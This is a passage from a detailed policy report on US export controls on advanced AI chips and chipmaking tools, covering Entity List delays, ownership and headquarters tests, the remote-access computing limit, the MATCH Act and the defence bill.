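This gap matters for a cloud company whose customers mainly run models, because the H20 can produce text for a single user faster than an H100. Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed narrows the gap in practice, although that policy does not bind independent resellers. Megaspeed may also have trouble finding somewhere to put new equipment, because Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide the seven firms with infrastructure, space or services.

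### The pause in listings

Megaspeed's listing was the first new one since October 2025. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that by June 2026 the gap was already the longest in more than a decade. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the committee had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the additions. One source said the backlog included at least 75 Chinese organisations in chip production, chipmaking tools and AI models. Others in the backlog had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones found in Poland. A third source said that officials had also identified dozens of companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

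According to several of the sources, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had been avoiding Chinese listings since late 2025 because he feared raising tensions with Beijing. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool. Luck compared the list to the arcade game whack-a-mole because new companies keep appearing. BIS replied that it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day against "bad actors". It did not directly explain why it had published nothing new, or comment on DeepSeek or CXMT.

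There is a serious case for holding back on new listings. China controls most of the supply of rare earths that American weapons, cars and chip factories need, and it could respond to a new round of listings by cutting exports. The legal standard covers foreign policy interests as well as security, and its wording, that BIS "may" list an organisation, leaves the decision to the agency's discretion. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports the pause as a positive signal for US-China relations.

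But an agency that thinks a listing would do more harm than good can already vote against it, and can appeal as far as the President if it loses. The rules set a 30-day deadline for voting but none for publication. If Reuters' sources are right, Commerce has used this gap as a veto that the voting rules do not give it. The charge that listings have become a bargaining chip is therefore well founded, though the public evidence comes mostly from unnamed officials and does not show what, if anything, China received in return.

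The practical effect varies by company. DeepSeek already needs a licence to import advanced AI chips because it is in China, so a listing would mainly extend that requirement to weaker chips and ordinary American goods. CXMT's suppliers already need a licence to supply any factory that makes advanced DRAM, and a listing could extend that to its older lines. The pause probably matters most for small trading companies that buy on behalf of others. One of Reuters' sources made this point about the drone suppliers, whose American sellers may not know what business their customers are in.

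## Subsidiaries and rented computing

An Entity List entry restricts the organisation it names, but a listed company can own dozens of companies that BIS has never named. A Chinese company can also rent time on chips located abroad. BIS has three tests for such cases, based on who owns the buyer, where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and who uses the computing power.

| Test | What triggers the licence requirement | Goods covered | Status in early December 2026 |
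|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Listed organisations own 50 per cent or more of the buyer | Usually everything subject to the EAR | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Headquarters | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country such as China | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | In force since November 2023 |
| Access | A foreign data centre gives such companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | In force since 19 November 2026 |

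### Half-owned by a listed company

Before September 2025, a listing covered a company's subsidiaries only if BIS named them too. BIS listed the server maker Inspur in 2023, for example, and added six of its subsidiaries two years later. In the meantime, suppliers could sell those subsidiaries anything that did not need a licence for another reason, as long as Inspur itself took no part in the deal.

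The Affiliates Rule, which BIS announced on 29 September 2025, removed the need to name each subsidiary. According to the press release in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more organisations on the Entity List or the Military End-User List falls under the same restrictions. Exporters have to add together the stakes of different listed owners.

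Suppose one listed company owns 30 per cent of a sensor maker in Shenzhen and another owns 20 per cent:

30 + 20 = 50 per cent

The sensor maker is restricted even if its two listed shareholders have never dealt with each other. If the smaller shareholder sold a 1 per cent stake to an unlisted investor, their combined holding would fall from 50 to 49 per cent and the restriction would lapse. A supplier would still have to look into the company before shipping, because BIS treats a significant minority stake as a red flag.

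Chains of companies work differently. If listed company A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, then A's economic share of C is only a quarter:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent

Suppose a restricted company, A, owns half of B, and B owns half of C. B counts as restricted because A owns half of it, so C is restricted too, although A's indirect share of C is only 25 per cent. But if A owned 49 per cent of B, and B owned all of C, neither B nor C would be restricted, although A's indirect share of C would be 49 per cent.

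The test is based on ownership, not control. Many Chinese internet companies control their operating businesses through contracts instead of shares, and these contracts do not count towards the ownership percentage. Restrictions also do not pass up from a subsidiary to its parent. Listing Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, would not have restricted Alibaba or its other subsidiaries even if the Affiliates Rule had been in force.

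In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register notice. It later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS again has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict.

### Where the parent company has its headquarters

The headquarters test covers far fewer goods but many more buyers, because a buyer does not have to be listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the test in a rule issued in October 2023. Since 17 November of that year, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to a company anywhere outside the United States if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If a Shanghai group bought the lens grinder in Munich, the grinder's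 suppliers would need a licence for a server that they could previously have shipped without one.

The Munich company could still buy ordinary goods without a licence. Nvidia would need one to sell it H20s, even though entry 3A090 doesn't cover them, because the government's April 2025 notice to Nvidia also applied to companies whose ultimate parent is in China. A company can avoid the headquarters test if its ultimate parent is elsewhere. Megaspeed, for example, is based in Singapore despite its Chinese origins. A Chinese founder could likewise set up a new holding company there. BIS might argue that the real headquarters had never moved, but it would need evidence about who ran the business.

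### The AI Diffusion Rule and a year of doubt

For about a year, the AI Diffusion Rule gave exporters reason to wonder whether the headquarters test still applied. The Biden administration published the rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in its last week in office. It exempted companies in 18 allied countries and territories from its worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. Most other countries could each receive 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and data-centre operators that met security conditions could apply for more. Orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year needed no licence. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed-weight models.

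Exporters had to comply with most of the changes by 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies and allied governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster, and the Trump administration promised a replacement.

The worldwide requirement had overlapped with the older headquarters test, so it was unclear whether that test still applied on its own. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that the test remained in force for subsidiaries anywhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving an ambiguity created by the retreat from the Diffusion Rule. A BIS spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said the guidance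 only clarified requirements in place since 2023.

NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* is more critical of the Commerce Department, reporting that the department itself created the opening in May 2025. Both accounts can be true. The requirement may have remained legally in force throughout, while sellers who saw no sign of enforcement supplied Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off the chips they already had, or bar suppliers from servicing them.

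### How much computing power a data centre may rent out

Even a well-enforced headquarters test does not stop a Chinese AI company from renting chips that someone else has bought. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, is aimed at this arrangement. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order now requires the term.) A seller needs a licence for advanced AI chips or servers if it knows that they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips those companies can use. For the H100:

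12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed it, as would four of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer import in a year without a licence. H100 servers at the limit would draw about a megawatt, whereas BIS had advised exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

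The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 have a combined score of about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. The company said the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the same speed per chip, 757 H100s would need about five months instead of two. A Chinese developer could therefore stay within the limit and still train a strong model of the 2024 generation, but more slowly. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that he expects the limit to cut China's access significantly, because training or running the leading models takes thousands of chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

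The limit applies to the amount of computing capacity a customer rents, regardless of how long the rental lasts. Renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while renting 700 for a year does not.

Chips in "linked data centres" count together towards the limit, so an operator cannot get under it by spreading them over several buildings. BIS uses the term for facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. Two halls in Johor that divide a customer's work between them are linked, and sites in different countries can be too.

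The rule is less clear about how operators should add up their customers' computing power. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in one building, each has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly resolve whether to combine them. A single Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one model across all ten sites would probably link them, but running a copy of a finished model at each site would not necessarily do so. The limit is therefore likely to be weaker against companies that mainly answer users' queries.

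### Checking the customer's customers

BIS expects a seller to collect information on how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The question about control is broader than the headquarters test, and BIS included it to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

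The licence requirement can also apply when a data centre's customer is working for a Chinese company. Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 1,000 H100s to a Dutch software company with no Chinese owner, which uses them to train a model for a carmaker in Shenzhen. The chip seller needs a licence if it knows of the arrangement, because the computing power is for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight notes that the same applies if the customer only provides models to a Chinese company.

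The obligation also continues after delivery. If the Thai data centre opens with only Thai customers and signs a large Chinese customer two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips have not moved. Whoever holds the chips then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn their buyers of this in writing, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement, because the de minimis limits do not apply when someone in the chain knows of the forbidden use.

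### The exclusion for recommendation systems

Computing power that Chinese companies use only for "commercial recommender systems" does not count. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that picks the next clip in a video app. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The supplier must report the arrangement, including the customer and the amount of computing power.

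The tool must be designed and used exclusively for recommendations, and one that generates text, images or software does not qualify. If a video company ranks clips on 2,000 H100s by day and runs a chatbot on them at night, it loses the exclusion. Both jobs use the same hardware, so a data centre would have to rely largely on what the customer told it, or monitor the customer's work. Katten also points out that the preamble contradicts the rule. Under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the rule exempts them.

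### The February deadline and the five countries

Data centres that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. BIS reviews these applications case by case, whereas it presumes denial for most direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

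The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though BIS appears to mean the 12 million limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. A data centre that lawfully installed its chips in 2024 and has changed nothing since may therefore struggle to tell which transaction needs a licence.

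BIS also addressed chips that are moved out of the data centre or never delivered to it. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS decides case by case, considering how well the country's own export controls work and how far it cooperates on enforcement. McGuire said that the four Asian countries had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. National Law Review (2026) reports that the requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the seller sends BIS monthly reports identifying the parties, the product and the quantity.

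An American cloud company therefore doesn't need a licence under the country requirement to fill a data centre in Johor with H100s. If it then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence under the access rule, which has no exemption for American operators abroad.

Under a separate arrangement, BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence in July 2026. Holland & Knight reports that sales to other buyers in the country now require a licence.

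### Whether BIS had already banned some rentals

BIS maintains that some of these rentals were illegal before November. The 2023 headquarters test applies to chips exported "for an entity" based in an embargoed country, and BIS says this phrase has always covered more than deliveries to such a company. Under its interpretation, a seller needed a licence if a Chinese company was the real purchaser or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

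This reading and the new limit cover different data centres. Consider a small operator with 400 H100s that rents 250 of them to a Chinese company, and a large one with 20,000 that rents out 5,000:

Small: 250 ÷ 400 = 62.5 per cent, or about 4 million TPP

Large: 5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 25 per cent, or about 79 million TPP

The small operator is under the new limit, but its main user is the Chinese company, so the operator's supplier would need a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. The large operator's rentals would have been legal before November but are now more than six times the limit.

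Lawyers have reacted with some surprise. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that a 2009 BIS opinion held that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and that BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable".

The positions can be reconciled. The older opinions concerned the rental of computing, while BIS now relies on the shipment of the chips to the data centre, which has always been an export or re-export. BIS may therefore be right about a seller that knew it was equipping a data centre for one Chinese customer. But the 2023 text did not mention rentals, and for years companies had an official opinion that seemed to permit them, so that text is a poor basis for penalising anyone who acted openly.

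WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the November rule, because the rule appears to regulate a service as well as goods. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, which suggests that it once thought it needed the extra powers. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. A company could argue in court that BIS has exceeded its powers, which is one of the few challenges still open to companies. Negotiators have agreed to attach remote-access provisions to the defence bill, and these might remove the doubt about BIS's authority.

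### Where the customers could go

The access rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips installed in the United States. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor can try to rent the same number or more near Washington. McGuire called this a huge loophole and predicted that Northern Virginia would become "the center of China AI" until the government closed it. He said that Commerce already had the authority to do so.

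The government does have more influence over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Malaysia. It can subpoena the operator, and the chips are unlikely to be smuggled to China. Separate restrictions also forbid Americans to support Chinese military-intelligence users. These points matter if the aim is to keep computing power from the Chinese military. But the gap in the rules is hard to defend if the aim is to stay ahead of China in AI, because a chip rented in Virginia does as much damage as one rented in Malaysia.

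The rule first burdens companies that try to comply. Operators have to track how much computing power each group of customers can use across linked sites, and may have to renegotiate contracts to learn who their customers serve. Katten recommends contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let operators audit and suspend customers, and advises lenders to check borrowers for the same risks. It adds that a data centre in Europe with ordinary customers can keep buying American chips. Such an operator mostly faces paperwork, but a small one may find it simpler to refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, including customers well under the limit.

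McGuire also expects smuggling to move from Malaysia to places such as Bhutan or Nepal, where the new country requirement does not apply. The limit on rentals would still apply there, but it would restrain only operators and sellers who tell the truth about their customers. BIS can add countries to the list, and has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. McGuire would go further and have the US government at least know about any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule would have done that for much of the world, but BIS formally repealed it in the same document that set the new limits.

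## Whole-country bans or named factories: the dispute over chipmaking tools

Chinese AI companies that cannot buy or rent enough American chips can use chips made in China, but Chinese factories still need imported tools to make them. BIS controls the most capable tools for every buyer in China, and controls a wider group of tools only for certain factories. Many members of Congress want to extend the whole-country control to much of that wider group, starting with immersion lithography machines.

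Their case rests on four claims:

- The same machine can make both old and advanced chips.
- A company can move a machine from an unrestricted factory to a restricted one.
- A company can split or rename a factory so that part of it escapes the restrictions.
- American officials cannot inspect Chinese factories well enough to catch this.

If all four claims are true, any rule that depends on knowing which factory will use a tool will let some tools reach restricted factories. The evidence is stronger for some of the claims than for others.

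### One machine for old and new chips

ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion machine, prints features of about 38 nm in one exposure. A factory can use it to make 28 nm chips, or finer ones by printing some layers in several passes. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that the dozen or so finest layers need two to four passes each. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips this way, so the same kind of lithography machine can make both older and more advanced chips.

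The method is expensive. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 per cent of its chips are usable. *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, reports an industry view that about 40 per cent of Chinese advanced chips made this way work, against the usual 80 per cent. But Chinese companies have been willing to pay the extra cost.

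The claim also holds for many etching and deposition tools, so it is hard to decide where controls should stop. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) recommended controlling every tool that can handle 300 mm wafers, because all advanced chips are made on wafers of that size. Most factories making chips at 90 nm or finer also use 300 mm wafers, so his rule would cover most of the equipment that a Chinese maker of car or washing-machine chips buys.

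### Moving machines and splitting factories

The sponsors of a bill to tighten the controls say that companies such as SMIC could buy tools for older factories and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). There is little public evidence that this has happened. In his testimony, McGuire warns of a "significant risk of diversion" from SMIC's unlisted subsidiaries, but does not identify any machine that was moved. A lithography machine takes up much of a room and needs recalibrating after a move, usually by the supplier's engineers, so ASML would have a good chance of noticing.

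A company may not need to move the machine, because it can upgrade the factory around it. SMIC describes its new factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28 nm plants. McGuire says evidence suggests they are working on much finer processes, but he does not set out that evidence. He also lists factories linked to Huawei that are often across the street from ones on the Entity List. He says another company on his list, GTX Semiconductor, was created to get around the restrictions on its parent, which is on the Entity List.

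Sister factories can also share the work on a single chip. In October 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis described an enclosed bridge that carried wafers between two SMIC buildings in Shanghai. Export rules tightly restricted sales to one building, but suppliers could still sell to the other, so tools there could work on wafers from the restricted building. BIS now treats such a bridge as a red flag, but wafers travel in sealed boxes and can be moved between buildings without one.

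McGuire helped develop American export controls and wants stronger ones, so his list is an advocate's selection. Still, there is good evidence for the splitting problem, which is hard to solve by adding names to the Entity List. The suspended Affiliates Rule would cover subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, but not a front company with different shareholders.

### What inspectors can see

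American officials can check a Chinese factory only if China's commerce ministry agrees to the visit. Even then, they see only what a production line is making that day. A whole-country rule avoids this problem because the exporter needs to know only the destination.

Toolmakers can see more of what happens in a chip factory than inspectors can. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at their customers' factories. An engineer who calibrates a machine every week probably has a good idea of what it is making. Governments could require toolmakers to report what their staff learn, since the companies have little commercial reason to volunteer it. A ban on servicing would end this source of information by removing the engineers.

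### What the toolmakers sold

The best evidence on sales is the data that the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained from five toolmakers for its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron together hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market, and they sold $38 billion of tools to China in 2024. Most of that money came from state-owned companies, whose share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue had more than doubled in two years.

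McGuire cites the report's finding that five factories under comprehensive American controls were among the top 30 customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. But BIS listed three of the five, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, only in December 2024, so they bought most of those tools before the listing.

The committee also makes a stronger comparison. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not freely supply more than tripled, while their total revenue from China grew by about half. That is what one would expect if allied companies were replacing American ones. The sales records identify the buyers but not the chips they made with the tools.

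### How many immersion machines China has

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, not counting those in foreign-owned factories in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, 270 of them are NXT:1980i machines, including about 90 bought in 2024 and 89 in 2025. ASML's China manager once gave a much larger total of about 1,400, but that included measuring equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*.

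AEI reached a similar figure for 2024 by applying China's estimated 70 per cent share to ASML's worldwide immersion sales:

129 × 0.7 ≈ 90

McGuire also gives 90 machines and 70 per cent, citing the Select Committee. ASML does not publish how many immersion machines it sells to each country, so outsiders cannot check these figures directly, but China's share of its revenue in those years makes them plausible.

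AEI then estimated what the machines could produce. At 275 wafers an hour, one machine running all year could make about 2.4 million passes over a wafer, so 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers. Huawei needs far fewer. AEI gives its 2026 target as 1.6 million processor dies. About 80 dies the size of those in its Ascend 910B fit on a wafer, and if 40 per cent of them work:

1,600,000 ÷ (80 × 0.4) = 50,000 wafers

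Even at 100 immersion passes per wafer, probably an overestimate, this comes to 5 million passes, or the work of about two machines running nonstop. Real machines stop for maintenance, and Chinese factories also make phone processors and memory, but the margin is very large. A shortage of lithography machines is therefore unlikely to limit Huawei's output today. Poor yields and memory shortages are more likely causes.

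In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown, who wrote the Center's study, defends a ban on new machines on the grounds that it would mainly limit how far China could expand later. According to the interview's summary, China could approach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing about 90 machines a year.

### Dutch and Japanese controls

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement on chipmaking tools in January 2023. Japan then brought 23 types of equipment under licence that July. The Netherlands, which had already kept extreme ultraviolet machines from China since 2019, began requiring licences for the NXT:2000i and better immersion machines in September 2023, and for the NXT:1980i a year later. McGuire's testimony describes the main differences from American controls as of November 2025:

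| Activity | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the most capable tools to China | Licence for the whole country | Largely the same |
| Selling other tools to advanced factories | Licence for any tool | Licence for certain advanced tools |
| Servicing tools at advanced factories | Licence for US persons | Largely unrestricted |
| Selling parts to Chinese toolmakers | Restricted for most of them | Unrestricted, except for parts specially designed for controlled tools |

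How much a licence requirement restricts sales depends on how officials decide applications. The Dutch government can still approve individual sales of the NXT:1980i, and if the Center's estimate is right, Chinese companies bought almost as many in the first full year of Dutch licensing as in the year before.

Washington has been asking its allies to restrict servicing for years. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from maintaining sensitive machines sold to China before the Dutch controls began. AEI says immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work on site. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the tools would be unusable within a year without this maintenance.

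ChinaTalk gives good reasons to doubt this. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local engineers, who could keep working on the same machines for a Chinese employer. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, because the lasers in immersion machines wear out and the main suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. But the Chinese company RSLaser might supply some replacements, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts.

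American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, but the factories kept running, and SMIC's most advanced plant expanded. McGuire credits Dutch and Japanese tools and maintenance, but local engineers may also have taken over some of the work. It is unclear how much each contributed, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if Dutch and Japanese companies withdrew too.

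### Foreign-owned factories in China

Whole-country rules also apply to factories in China owned by companies from US allies. Samsung makes NAND memory in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and took over a NAND plant in Dalian that Intel had built. These three factories and TSMC's factory in Nanjing lost their standing exemption, known as validated end-user status, on 31 December 2025.

At the end of that year, Reuters reported that Washington had approved annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026. The companies could keep their factories supplied, but now depended on a yearly decision. BIS had called the old arrangement a loophole that let foreign companies bring tools into China that American chipmakers could not freely send there. The change addresses that difference but does little to stop diversion, because the companies already have strong reasons to keep their best equipment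 away from Chinese rivals.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would write many tool controls into law and press allies to adopt the same ones. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in April, and offered a revised version in June as U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), an amendment to the annual defence bill. The two texts differ on several important points:

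| Provision | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion lithography | All machines | Machines that can print features of 45 nm or less |
| Companies covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, through a reference to an earlier law |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear review policy |

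The change to the lithography provision makes little difference, because immersion machines easily meet the 45 nm test. The June text also has no overlay criterion, which is what keeps the NXT:1980i out of the current whole-country control. A Shanghai company that wanted the machine to make washing-machine chips would therefore need a licence, and officials would presume denial.

Both texts cover every Chinese toolmaker and any factory in China that makes advanced chips, including Huawei's, so the list of companies matters less than it seems. But the June text covers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and their affiliates only if they were already under certain American controls on 1 January 2026. A sister factory that BIS had not restricted by then could fall outside the provision unless officials showed that it made advanced chips, which is the problem the bill is supposed to solve. The whole-country control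 on lithography machines would still apply to that factory.

The new controls exempt existing factories that foreign companies own and run, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. The exemption would end if the owner sold the plant to a Chinese company, and it would not cover new factories.

After 240 days, the responsible officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls, or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to bring the named countries' equipment under American jurisdiction, for example by removing those countries' exemption from the foreign direct product rule. It could lift the controls once an ally complied, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own. The law would expire after five years, so it would probably bind the next president for only part of a term.

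### Objections and replies

ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up Chinese development of competing machines.

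The Dutch government objects mainly to the threat behind the deadline. It calls the MATCH Act's reach over Dutch companies "unacceptable" and prefers to license sales case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also opposes the bill. Supporters reply that American toolmakers gave up this business in 2022 on the assumption that the allies would follow, and that years of negotiation have not closed the gap. That is a fair complaint about servicing, but it does not address the Dutch objection that an American law should not decide what a Dutch company does in China.

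The Economist objects that the ban would hurt ordinary industry. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new immersion machines. Supplies of older memory chips would also suffer when prices are already soaring. McGuire agrees that tighter tool controls would slow this production, but he sees that as a benefit. He cites a projection that China's share of the world's mature chips will rise from 34 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2027, and warns that the United States could come to depend on them. A reader who thinks export controls should target military and AI uses will see the slowdown as a harm, because most of these chips have nothing to do with either.

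Supporters of a countrywide ban have the better argument on substitution for the next few years. Chinese manufacturers plan to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, while ASML makes about 130 a year. A ban would deprive China of many more machines than its own industry could supply. But it would also give every Chinese chipmaker a reason to buy and help improve domestic machines, which now compete with ASML's better ones.

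The Economist also quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist, who says that if ASML could no longer service its machines, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned Chinese lithography company. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Chinese companies could already dismantle a machine, but they would risk losing ASML's help with all the others. A complete servicing ban would remove that deterrent, while a licence requirement would preserve some of it if BIS granted some licences.

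### The defence bill

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Pressure to add chip controls grew after the Nvidia scandal. On 12 November, three House committee chairmen called for the final bill to include the MATCH Act and three other export-control measures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions.

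Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from congressional negotiators on 3 December. Eastland reports that the package will include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, with minimal changes. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking software.

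As in the June text, ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, instead of facing an outright ban. That gives much of the decision back to BIS, which approved nearly all the applications to supply SMIC in the months around the company's listing. Depending on how strict the administration is, the provision could stop nearly all maintenance or let most of it continue.

Negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the chip measures are less certain to survive. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got another chip measure removed from that year's bill.

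## Universities and civilian research caught by the controls

Export controls on universities can affect civilian research as well as weapons research, because the two often share a campus, a purchasing office and a computer cluster. Controls can over-capture by restricting harmless researchers, as the chip thresholds did with gaming cards, or under-capture by missing people or goods that do pose the risk. A ban on chipmaking tools for all of China would raise a similar problem, slowing the production of washing-machine chips as well as military ones.

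### Listing a university or only its laboratories

A Chinese university might have thirty departments, three of which work on weapons (missile guidance, radar and explosives), while the others teach subjects such as dentistry, hydrology and law. If BIS puts the whole university on the Entity List, an American company needs a licence to sell the dentists a microscope, and BIS will probably refuse. The other 27 departments would then lose access to American goods because of work they have no part in.

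BIS could list only the three laboratories instead. The dentists would get their microscope, but the radar engineers could order an American oscilloscope through the physics department. An exporter who knew this would need a licence, because the listed laboratory is the real user, but exporters usually see only an order from the university's purchasing office. The university could also move the radar engineers into a new institute that BIS has not named. Access to computing is even harder to restrict, since any department with an account can run programs on a shared cluster.

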